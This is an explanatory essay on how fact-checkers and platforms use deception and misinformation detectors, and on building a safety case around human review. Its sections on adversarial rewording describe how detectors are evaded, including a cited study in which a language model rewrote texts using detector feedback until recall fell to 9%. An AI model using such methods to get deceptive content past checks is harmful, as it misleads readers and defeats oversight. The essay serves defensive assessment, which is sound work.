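# Deception detectors in fact-checking and the safety case for human review under adversarial rewording

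## What deception detectors do and how fact-checkers use them

A deception detector is a model that scores how likely a text is to be deceptive or false. Some detectors examine the wording of a text, while others examine the evidence for it or how readers react to it. Fact-checking organisations and social media platforms use the scores to review the most suspect items first, because people publish far more each day than any team can read. Usually, the detector only selects items for review, and a fact-checker decides how to classify each one and what should happen to it.

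Writers can try to get past a detector by changing their wording while keeping their meaning, which is called adversarial rewording. An organisation whose detector faces such attempts may have to show an editor, a funder or a regulator that the system is still acceptably safe. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Human review is the obvious safeguard for a safety case to rely on, but how far it can do so depends first on where in the process the review happens.

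### From publication to verdict

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, builds its own software, which it describes in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). The software first collects material from newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard (the record of debates in the UK Parliament). It then turns speech into text and splits everything into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. One item that went through this process was a misreported study of prostate cancer screening.

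Several models then add labels. One, trained on 10,000 labelled examples, assigns each article to topics from a fixed list of 17. Another sorts claims, the checkable parts of sentences, by type. Full Fact built this classifier on BERT, a language model from Google, and uses it, for example, to discard predictions, which nobody can verify. The labelling cuts the number of items from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. Each claim also gets a "checkworthiness" score, which estimates how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Every morning the staff see the highest-scoring claims, grouped by topic.

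That morning list is the queue. Other systems flag an item, meaning they signal that it should go to a person, whenever its score passes a fixed threshold. A ranked list has much the same effect because people stop reading somewhere down the list. Full Fact's staff can also search all the media it monitors by keyword and filter the results, whether or not a claim reached the morning list.

From here on, people do most of the work. In the screening case, a fact-checker saw the claim in the tool and contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which corrected its coverage. If a claim needs a full article, the fact-checker reads it closely, traces any statistics to their source, offers a right of reply where appropriate and writes the piece, which colleagues then review and edit. Software helps with minor tasks such as reverse image search. After publication,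 a matching tool compares new material with recent fact checks and alerts staff to repeats. Full Fact used it to catch several MPs making the same misleading claim about migrant numbers.

The fact-checker still decides whether to pursue a claim, what it means, whether it is true and how to word the verdict. But the scores largely determine which few of the third of a million sentences the fact-checker sees.

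### False, deceptive or worth checking

A text is false if what it states is untrue. It is deceptive if its author wants readers to believe something the author thinks is untrue. An author can deceive with accurate sentences by leaving out a fact that would change what readers conclude. A claim is worth checking if knowing whether it is true would matter to enough people, and such a claim may well be correct.

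False statements often involve no deception, as when someone passes on a wrong vaccine statistic in good faith. Satire can also become misinformation as it spreads. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists accusations of fraud in New York's mayoral election that the news agency AFP traced to a satirical source. The same false statement was a joke in one place and misinformation elsewhere, and a model that sees only the text has little basis for distinguishing the two.

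Fact-checkers mostly don't judge whether an author intended to deceive. In the programme that Meta, Facebook's parent company, runs with outside organisations, they can rate a post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. None of these ratings requires a finding that the author lied. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the partners prioritise provably false claims that are "timely, trending and consequential" and pass over minor inaccuracies.

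People blur these distinctions when they describe software. Full Fact's developers wrote in early 2025 that they never use a model to judge whether a claim is true, because no model could do so reliably. Yet a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, described the same software as flagging the claims "most likely to mislead or cause harm". Anyone judging a safety case should find out which label the model was trained on. A check-worthiness model can find nearly everything the staff want to look at and still miss many of the deceptive items, so results on one task are weak evidence of performance on the other.

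### The basic measures

In an imaginary batch of 100 items, 20 are deceptive and 80 are truthful. A detector gives each item a score between 0 and 1, which developers often call the detector's confidence.

| Score | Deceptive items | Truthful items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 24 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

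The threshold is the score above which an item goes to a person. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags 14 deceptive items and 8 truthful ones, 22 in all. That gives the following figures:

- Recall, the share of deceptive items that the detector flags, is 14/20, or 70%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of truthful items that it wrongly flags, is 8/80, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are deceptive, is 14/22, or about 64%.
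- AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random deceptive item above a random truthful one. The batch contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. Counting a pair in the same score band as half, the detector gets 1,394 of them right, so the AUC is about 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5.

Unlike AUC, the other measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.4 raises recall to 85%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 25%, reduces precision to about 46%, and gives reviewers 37 items to read instead of 22. Precision also depends on how common deception is. If only 20 items in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector at the original threshold of 0.6, with the same recall and false-positive rate as before, would flag 14 deceptive items and 98 truthful ones, for a precision of 12.5%. Precision measured on a test set that is half deceptive is therefore a very poor guide to precision on a newsroom's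 own queue.

Even a perfect reviewer sees only the items that the detector scores at 0.6 or above. The reviewer clears all 8 false alarms and correctly identifies the 14 deceptive items, but the 6 deceptive items that scored below 0.6 stay in circulation. If authors then reword 4 of the 14 so that they also score below 0.6, recall falls from 70% to 50%. The reviewer now receives 18 items instead of 22, 10 of them deceptive, and could mistake the drop for a day with fewer deceptive items.

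### Detectors in newsrooms and on platforms

Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports on a pilot of its tools with the Arab Fact-Checking Network from 2023 to 2025. More than 25 member organisations used the tools, and 15 of them completed surveys before and after. Thirteen of the 15 said the tools significantly sped up their work. Twelve could now check speeches live, including seven that previously could not do so at all. Before the pilot, only one organisation typically spent less than an hour a day on monitoring; afterwards, eight said they could extract claims in under an hour. These measures are not quite the same, but the direction is clear. Members published more than 145 fact checks with the tools' support over four months. Google cut its funding in 2025, and the network's members lost access.

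Full Fact is reporting on its own product, about ten of the organisations that used it did not complete the surveys, and the answers are the respondents' own impressions. I still believe the main finding, that monitoring got faster, because a tool that transcribes speeches and ranks claims would almost certainly save some time.

The surveys covered speed and reach but did not measure what share of misleading claims the tools missed, so the pilot does not establish the tools' recall.

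Unlike Full Fact, TrueMedia, a project at Georgetown University, assesses whether text is true. It also checks whether images and audio are AI-generated, which is a separate question because a generated picture can illustrate a true story. TrueMedia's stated rule is that a human checks every decision a model makes. Read literally, the rule covers items the model passes as true as well as those it marks false, which makes it much stronger than a rule to review only flagged items. This is feasible when users upload items one at a time, but not for a third of a million sentences a day.

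Meta's programme is the largest case of the more common arrangement. It began in December 2016, and from early on the company used readers' behaviour to find stories to check. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) mentions reports that a story was false and comments expressing disbelief. Meredith Carden, then the company's head of news integrity partnerships, wrote in *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) that machine learning was the "primary way" of surfacing possible false news, but that fact-checkers chose freely from the resulting list and could rate stories that were not on it, and often did. Rating stories from outside the list matters for safety because it does not depend on the detector.

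Outside the United States, the programme still works in much this way, with two automated steps that matter for any claim about human review. First, Meta may temporarily show a post lower in the feed because a model predicts that it contains misinformation, before any fact-checker has looked at it. Second, once a fact-checker has rated a post, software adds the same notice to identical and nearly identical copies. The software generally does not label posts that make a similar claim in other words, which is reasonable because a small change in wording can change whether a claim is true. As a result, a reworded copy of a debunked post generally carries no notice until a fact-checker rates it separately.

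### Community Notes and the supply of reviewers

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the programme in the United States, where Community Notes has since replaced it. Volunteer contributors find posts themselves or work from other users' requests, and write short notes that link to a source. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if contributors who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, and it does not affect how widely the post can spread.

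In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Contributors can write notes, but the public cannot see them yet. Meta says it is making no changes to third-party fact-checking during the test (Engadget, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*), but that it will look at publishing notes and moving away from the fact-checkers once it is confident in the product. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, counts 14 organisations in the region that take part in the existing fact-checking programme, and has asked Meta to keep both the programme and Community Notes.

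Meta published very few notes at first. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that it published about 900 in the first six months in the United States, while it labelled roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The European figure presumably includes all the automatic labels on copies, so the comparison overstates the gap in human work. By September 2026 the total had passed 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors, or 0.036 published notes per contributor, as Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta now says that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old US programme.

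However, the number of notes does not show how many false posts they reach. Of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, Mantzarlis found a corrective note on 3.0%, compared with 20.5% for the equivalent system on X. These percentages are roughly recall figures, but they use the posts AFP chose to check in place of the full set of false posts, and those posts are not a random sample. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time. The newest figures come from the month before the November 2026 US midterms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes and found that about a quarter concerned US politics. Some of these corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary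 context instead of checking facts.

Volunteers thus do a different job from the professionals, who are losing money. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, took part in Meta's programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The programme provided 34.3% of respondents' average income in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), so a wider withdrawal by Meta would hurt. Most projects have kept going so far, but in survey results cited in the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), three-quarters of fact-checkers were financially vulnerable or in crisis and more than a third had cut staff in the past year.

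Full Fact received over £1m from Google, directly or through funds that Google supports, in the year before it announced that all of that support had ended or lapsed (Full Fact, 2025). It kept its AI tools and team structure, but told Press Gazette that it was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier (*Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*). The software could still score a third of a million sentences a day with half the staff. A desk with fewer reviewers has to raise its threshold or leave flags unread, and in both cases more deceptive items go unreviewed.

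## Stating the safety claim and what human review can support

A fact-checking desk that tells its editor "a person checks every flag" is describing a procedure, and it could follow that procedure and still let most deceptive items through. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must ultimately be about an outcome, that the system is safe enough, rather than about the methods its makers used. The desk therefore has to state the outcome it is promising before anyone can work out how far human review supports it.

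### How a safety case is built

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have adopted them since. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which comes from a British club of safety engineers, sets out the parts:

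- The overall claim stands at the top, with a statement of the context in which the author expects it to hold.
- Supporting claims stand beneath it, and may need support of their own. Together they form the argument.
- Every line of argument should end in evidence, such as a test result.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The claim above it holds only if the assumption does.

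For instance, a desk might claim that its system finds at least 70% of deceptive items. It could support this by claiming that the detector flags at least 78% of deceptive items and that reviewers confirm at least 90% of those. Test results would support each figure, assuming the test items resemble the ones the desk receives.

Setting out the argument like this helps a sceptical reader find its weakest point but, as the working group warns, does not make the argument true. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, covers the structure of such a case but places no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a desk could in principle meet the standard with a worthless argument.

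The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises project teams to replace early assumptions with evidence from testing and analysis, and to treat evidence against a claim as a shortfall to fix. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise a newer method, Assurance 2.0, in which claims can state probabilities and authors record doubts about the argument as "defeaters". Both features suit a deception detector, because its recall is a probability and opponents are trying to lower it.

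Developers of advanced AI have also adopted safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan think these developers have left out much of the method. In their view, the argument in the AI literature is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Safety engineers start earlier, by identifying hazards and designing the system to reduce them, and they keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

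The criticism matters for a deception detector because authors can change their wording after the desk finishes testing. Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attack. A desk that faces adversarial rewording needs elements of both kinds of case. Engineers can estimate how often a worn part will fail, but an author who finds a wording that gets through can use it every day.

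### A top claim for a fact-checking desk

For an imaginary desk, the top claim might read:

> The desk monitors about 10,000 English-language news posts a day. The detector and the reviewers together identify at least 70% of the deceptive posts within a day and wrongly label no more than 2% of the truthful ones. These rates hold even when authors reword posts to avoid detection.

The 70% and 2% are illustrations, and an editor would have to decide what the desk can tolerate. The claim limits both kinds of error because a desk could find every deceptive post by labelling every post deceptive. The desk also has to define "deceptive" as something its reviewers can establish. Fact-checkers seldom judge intent, so "deceptive" might mean any post they would rate false or missing context.

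The desk can then split the claim by hazard and argue that it has dealt with each one.

| Hazard | Supporting claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deceptive item is missed | The system finds at least 70% of deceptive items, including reworded ones | The detector's recall on original and reworded items; reviewers' decisions on items known to be deceptive |
| A truthful item is wrongly labelled | The system labels no more than 2% of truthful items as deceptive | The false-positive rate on the desk's own items; reviewers' decisions on known false alarms; corrections after publication |
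| Reviewers are overloaded | Reviewers can read every flag within a day without hurrying | Flags per day, minutes per flag, staff hours and the size of the backlog |
| The tool is trusted beyond its tested use | The desk uses the detector only on languages, topics and kinds of text that it has tested | A record of tested uses, and a rule for testing again after any change |

Overload and misplaced trust cause much of their harm through the first two hazards. Reviewers with too many flags either leave some unread, so deceptive items stay in circulation, or rush and confirm more false alarms. If the desk uses a detector on a new kind of text, the detector may miss more deceptive items and raise more false alarms without anyone noticing. For example, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, trained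 a detector on remembered and invented autobiographical stories. Its results on those stories are weak evidence of how it would handle a post about migration statistics.

Arguing by hazard also assumes that the list of hazards is complete, which is the working group's own example of an assumption. One likely omission is any action that software takes before a person reviews the item. Meta's programme outside the United States, for example, may demote a post because a model predicts that it contains misinformation. A fact-checker who later clears the post cannot restore the readers it lost in the meantime. The false-positive rate for that step is the detector's, however good the reviewers are. The desk should therefore add a supporting claim that nothing happens to a flagged item until a reviewer has decided.

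### The detector and the reviewer in series

An item gets a "deceptive" verdict only if the detector flags it and a reviewer then confirms the flag. Four numbers describe this process:

- r is the detector's recall.
- f is the detector's false-positive rate.
- s is the share of deceptive flags that the reviewer confirms.
- c is the share of false flags that the reviewer rejects.

Out of D deceptive items, the detector flags r × D. The reviewer confirms a share s of those, which makes r × s × D correct verdicts. Out of T truthful items, the detector flags f × T, and the reviewer wrongly confirms a share 1 − c of those. Dividing by D and T gives the rates for the whole system:

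**System recall = r × s**

**System false-positive rate = f × (1 − c)**

Since s and 1 − c both lie between 0 and 1, review can lower the false-positive rate and recall or leave them unchanged, but it cannot raise either. The desk wants fewer false positives, but the same limit means that the system's recall cannot exceed r. A perfect reviewer, with s = 1, keeps recall at r, and every deceptive flag that a reviewer wrongly clears lowers it.

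The ceiling holds no matter how skilled the reviewers are. To exceed it, the desk has to find deceptive items that the detector missed, through readers' reports, its own searches or an audit of unflagged items. If these routes find and confirm a share t of the missed items, system recall becomes r × s + (1 − r) × t.

The formulas are exact if the desk measures s and c on the items the detector flags. If the desk measures them on other items, it has to assume independence, meaning that a reviewer's chance of judging an item correctly does not depend on whether the detector flagged it or what score the detector gave it. Anyone who lowers r to represent rewording but leaves s unchanged similarly assumes that rewording does not affect how reviewers judge the items that still reach the queue.

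These assumptions can fail in several ways. The detector may catch mostly crude fabrications, which people also spot easily, so s is higher among flags than among all deceptive items. Rewording may also make the remaining flags harder for people to judge, so that s falls along with r. A reviewer who sees the score may defer to it, which raises s but lowers c. The ceiling still holds in all these cases, but the system may fall further below it than the desk calculated, or label more truthful items as deceptive.

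### Ten thousand items a day

Suppose that 2% of the desk's 10,000 daily items are deceptive, so 200 are deceptive and 9,800 are truthful. Kleinberg and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further on labelled examples) and obtained r = 0.80 and f = 0.24 on unaltered stories. With the same rates, the desk's detector would flag 160 deceptive items and 2,352 truthful ones each day.

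Suppose also that s = 0.9 and c = 0.95. These values are assumptions about fact-checkers who look up the evidence, since people who judged the stories by reading them did no better than chance. The reviewers then confirm 144 deceptive items and wrongly confirm about 118 truthful ones as deceptive.

If authors reword every deceptive item and r falls to 0.09, the detector flags 18 deceptive items, and the reviewers confirm about 16. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports this recall after a language model had up to ten tries at each text with feedback from the detector. The table also shows the case where authors reword only half of the deceptive items.

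| | None reworded | Half reworded | All reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive items flagged | 160 | 89 | 18 |
| Truthful items flagged | 2,352 | 2,352 | 2,352 |
| Deceptive items confirmed | 144 | 80 | 16 |
| Truthful items wrongly confirmed | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| System recall | 72% | 40% | 8% |
| System false-positive rate | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Share of "deceptive" verdicts that are correct | 55% | 41% | 12% |

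The last column is a severe case because it assumes that every deceptive item is reworded. It also combines figures from two similar classifiers. Both teams fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of stories, and both models classified 78% of the unaltered test stories correctly. However, the three figures do not describe any single detector, and neither team tested its model on news posts.

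With no rewording, the system exceeds the 70% target by only two percentage points. If authors reword a share w of the deceptive items, the detector's recall is 0.80 − 0.71w, and the top claim fails once w passes about 3%, which takes seven of the day's 200 items. Better reviewers would help a little at that level of rewording, but if authors reword everything, even perfect reviewers would find only 18 of the 200. To get back to 70% in that case with the original reviewers, the desk would have to find about 124 of the 182 missed items by other routes.

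The reviewers would have trouble noticing the attack from the size of their queue, which shrinks by less than 6%, from 2,512 flags to 2,370. The total number of "deceptive" verdicts falls by about half, from 262 to 134, which is easier to spot, but reviewers could still mistake it for normal daily variation.

The top claim should also limit the share of "deceptive" verdicts that are wrong. The system's false-positive rate is 1.2% throughout, within the 2% limit, yet 45% of its "deceptive" verdicts are wrong even without rewording, because truthful items are much more common than deceptive ones. Editors would not accept that error rate. For 90% of "deceptive" verdicts to be correct without rewording, reviewers would have to reject about 99.3% of false flags instead of 95%.

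Before review, the detector's precision is 6.4% on the desk's items, compared with the 78% Kleinberg and colleagues measured on a test set that was about half deceptive.

All these figures assume that the reviewers read every flag, so the desk cannot support its claim about missed items without also supporting its claim about workload. Reading 2,512 flags a day at five minutes each would take 209 hours, or about 26 people working eight-hour shifts. If the desk could read only 500 of them, chosen at random, it would confirm about 29 deceptive items, for a system recall of 14%. That is nearly as bad as the result when authors reword everything, although reading the highest-scoring flags first should help.

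### Can a reviewer make things worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that relying on a human reviewer can even do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws, and found two flaws.

The first flaw is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to automated systems, which is known as automation bias. This leads to commission errors, when people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. In one case that Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. People also override good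 advice, as when American judges detain defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommends releasing.

The second flaw follows from the first. Officials may adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected if they believe a human reviewer will catch its errors. When it fails, they can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

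Both kinds of automation error would worsen the imaginary desk's results. If commission errors reduced c from 0.95 to 0.90, the number of truthful items wrongly labelled each day would double, from about 118 to 235. Omission errors would reduce t, the share of missed items that staff find by other routes. Fact-checkers who trusted the tool to flag everything important might stop doing their own searches, and the desk could then find fewer deceptive items than it did without a detector.

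The first flaw is probably milder in fact-checking than research on police and judges suggests, provided that reviewers have time to check the evidence. Green writes about government, though he notes that much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. A fact-checker can often find the original study or the full speech, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will offend again. Fact-checking desks also adopt detectors mainly because software can read more than people can. Governments often adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to correct them. Even in government the record is mixed, since Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many errors by a child-welfare tool.

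The second flaw applies in full even if reviewers do their job well. If authors reworded everything, the desk could truthfully announce that a person had approved every verdict, even on a day when it missed 184 of 200 deceptive items. An editor or funder who heard only the announcement would reasonably but wrongly feel reassured.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. They would experiment first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use the tool, publish the results for public approval, and keep monitoring after adoption. Until they have such evidence, he thinks they should assume by default that oversight does not work, though he does not conclude that organisations should remove the people who oversee algorithms.

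This is a good rule for a safety case too, because it requires the desk to measure s and c instead of assuming them. The test should use the same screen, time pressure and low share of deceptive items as a normal working day. The desk should compare the results with those of fact-checkers working without the detector. Good values of s and c would still answer only the first part of Green's objection. The desk would also have to measure r separately, on reworded text, and report it alongside them.

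### What the EU asks of platforms

European law requires some of this information from platforms, though not a safety case. The official text of the Digital Services Act, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2022), applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information that their users provide. It covers any such service with users in the EU, wherever the company is based, and has applied to all online intermediaries there since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. The duties depend on the kind of service:

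- All intermediary services must explain in their terms and conditions how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review.
- They must also report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and describe any safeguards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.
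- Hosting services, which store users' content, must give reasons when they restrict a post as illegal or against their terms. The reasons must include any use of automated means in the decision. Demotion counts as a restriction, as well as removal.
- Online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which the platform cannot leave to software alone. The same exemption for smaller firms applies.

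Meta has to meet these duties for Facebook and Instagram. A fact-checking desk that monitors other people's posts and publishes its own articles is not acting as an intermediary, so the duties do not apply to that work. If a platform uses the desk's verdicts to restrict posts, the platform has to give the reasons and handle the complaints.

These provisions require human involvement only after a platform has restricted a post, and the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. A platform could demote a post automatically, explain why and wait for a complaint, which is a much weaker safeguard than the desk's rule that nothing happens before review.

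The duty to report errors is also vague. The Act itself does not specify whether "rate of error" means the share of deceptive posts that the tool misses or the share of truthful posts that it wrongly flags, although it allows the European Commission to set templates for the reports. A platform that counted only the automated decisions it reversed after complaints would measure some of its false positives but not its recall.

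Complaints have a similar bias. When a platform demotes a post, its author knows and can object. Someone who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up, but the Act requires a reporting system only for illegal content, and many deceptive posts are legal. If the detector misses one of those, the Act doesn't guarantee readers a way to bring it to a reviewer.

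## Choosing what the detector examines

A reviewer can confirm only what the detector flags, so the desk needs a detector that authors cannot easily evade. How easily they can evade it depends largely on what it examines. A wording classifier examines the language of a text, a claim matcher compares the text's claim with earlier fact-checks, and an evidence checker looks for information that supports or contradicts the claim. Authors have complete control over their own wording but much less over what fact-checkers and newspapers have published.

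### One false claim in two wordings

Suppose that the council in Eastmere, an invented town, has closed one of its nine libraries to pay for a new town hall. Two posts exaggerate this:

> Eastmere council has closed four of its nine libraries to pay for a new town hall.

> Eastmere had nine libraries until the council shut four of them to fund its new town hall.

Developers train a wording classifier on texts already labelled deceptive or truthful. The model learns which language patterns go with each label and scores a new text by the patterns it contains. It has no information about Eastmere's libraries. If it gave the first post 0.7 and the second 0.5, a desk with a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the first. Rewording can change almost every pattern the classifier uses, except those tied to the subject, since a post about libraries has to refer to them somehow. The classifier also struggles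 when a small edit changes whether a post is true. Changing "four" to "one" makes the first post true, but the score would probably barely move.

A claim matcher searches a collection of earlier fact-checks for the one closest to a new claim. *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a survey of the field, places this step between picking out claims worth checking and deciding whether they are true. If a match exists, the system links the post to that fact-check. If not, the pipeline in AI Singapore's *Building Fact-Checking Systems* (2025) retrieves evidence. Matching can also connect a claim in one language to a fact-check in another.

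If a fact-checker has already corrected the first Eastmere post, a matcher that compares words may rank the correction too low when it processes the second. A matcher that compares meanings should do better, though the desk would have to test that. Rewording can keep the system from finding the earlier fact-check, but it cannot change the conclusion. When a match fails, the desk loses some time if an evidence checker takes over, but misses the post if matching is the only route to a reviewer. The matcher may also link the true version, with one library closed, to the correction of the false one, but a reviewer can spot that mistake.

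A matcher cannot help with a claim nobody has checked, and it is unclear how common such claims are. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) ran his own automated checker on 82 photos from X and remarks that most fact-checking reuses older work. But old photos often circulate again unchanged, which makes them easier to match than claims. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) cites a study in which the American fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact matched on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022. A desk that relies on matching should therefore search several organisations' archives.

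An evidence checker retrieves documents about the claim, compares them with it and predicts a verdict. Some systems also write a justification, according to Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*. For Eastmere, the system might find the council's list of open branches and a report in the local paper. Rewording can disrupt the search, and Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which informal phrasing cut one retriever's recall of the right documents from 90% to 72.2%. It can also cause errors in the comparison. But rewording doesn't change how many libraries closed, so once the system has the list, it can compare the four closures claimed in both posts with the one the list shows.

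Some evidence checkers search more than once, which should help when awkward wording leads to a poor first query. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system built around a small language model that plans its web searches, summarises what it finds, searches again and then gives a verdict. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems that used much larger models. This figure is not comparable with the 78% accuracy of the story classifiers, because ClaimCheck judges claims about the world.

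### Why invented accounts might read differently

Classifiers that use wording to detect deception rest on a theory about memory. The Undeutsch hypothesis holds that descriptions of events people experienced differ from descriptions of events they made up. Reality Monitoring, a theory Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981, offers an explanation. Experience leaves more sensory traces in memory than imagination does, so truthful accounts tend to include more detail about the setting and what the person perceived.

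Each of these differences is small, which helps explain why people who judge by intuition barely beat chance. A model can do better by combining many weak signals. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis cited by Pfründer and colleagues, pooled 3,653 models and found a mean accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual models can fall well outside it. Accuracy also varied with how researchers had established which texts were true.

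The average accuracy is good evidence that wording carries some information about deception, but a fact-checking desk can't use it to predict how well a detector will work on its own queue. If 2% of posts are deceptive, a model that labels every post truthful is 98% accurate and detects no deception. The desk needs to know the recall and the false-positive rate separately, both measured on the kind of text it checks.

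### From stories and reviews to news claims

Pfründer and colleagues trained several classifiers on autobiographical stories and then tried them on hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Three of the classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy on stories | AUC on stories | Accuracy on reviews | AUC on reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 76% | 0.84 | 58% | 0.59 |
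| BERT | 79% | 0.85 | 58% | 0.62 |
| SentenceBERT | 78% | 0.86 | 51% | 0.51 |

SentenceBERT wrongly classified 22% of the truthful stories as deceptive, but 79% of the truthful reviews. The error rate rose because the classifier was applied to a different kind of text, not because any author had reworded anything.

Other researchers have trained models that work on fake reviews or court transcripts, so the approach is not limited to stories. But a trained model is hard to transfer from one kind of text to another, so a fact-checking desk would have to train and test a model on news claims.

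Even then, the theory gives little reason to expect success. For the collection of stories, researchers asked some participants to describe events from their own lives and others to invent stories from summaries of those events, so they knew which stories were invented. Someone who posts a claim about Eastmere's libraries, true or false, probably took it from another post, a newspaper or a council document, and may have no memory of the event to leave traces in the text. A person who shares a false claim in good faith has no reason to write differently from someone who shares a true one, and editors rewrite news reports in a house style. Hotel reviews are closer to the stories than news claims are, since reviewers at least claim to have stayed at the hotel, but the story classifiers did badly even on hotel reviews.

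A wording classifier can still be useful against misinformation on a narrow topic. In Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, the data scientist Zois Boukouvalas describes a model for tweets about Covid-19 that agreed with human fact-checkers roughly 90% of the time. Such a model may have learned which claims were circulating during the pandemic, and this is useful until new claims appear. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher on information integrity, says in the same article that models trained on particular periods, topics or platforms are too inflexible for real-world use. The desk could test for this by training a model on one period and measuring its recall on the next.

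### Do detectors only repeat their labels?

Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025), in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, argue that a fake-news detector reproduces the judgements in its training data and has no independent way to tell what is true.

Experts can disagree on whether an article is misleading, whereas most people agree on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. To keep their own bias out, researchers often take the labels for training and testing detectors from outside organisations, but those organisations may also be biased and may not explain their methods. The detector then learns to predict the organisation's judgement. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, high accuracy shows that the detector predicts that judgement well, but the test cannot reveal errors that both sets of labels share.

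Aïmeur and colleagues also point out that a detector can perform well overall while missing a rare but important kind of falsehood. Suppose 180 of the desk's 200 deceptive items are about politics and 20 are about medicine. A detector that flags 160 of the political items and none of the medical ones has a recall of 80%. That would meet many targets, but readers would still see every false medical claim.

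A flag only prompts a review, so the detector does not have to determine whether Eastmere closed four libraries, provided that a fact-checker does so before the desk publishes anything. A detector that reproduced questionable labels would waste some of the reviewers' time, but they could overrule it. This answers much of the objection about false alarms, and the objectors do not want to abandon detectors. In *Aletheia*, Sallami and Aïmeur (2025) present their own browser extension, which retrieves evidence and uses a language model to explain its assessment.

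Human review does not help with deceptive items that the detector fails to flag. If the people who labelled the training data overlooked a kind of deception, the detector will probably overlook it too, and reviewers will have no reason to check those items. The desk should therefore ask who labelled the data, what rules they followed and how often they disagreed. It should also report recall separately for each important topic.

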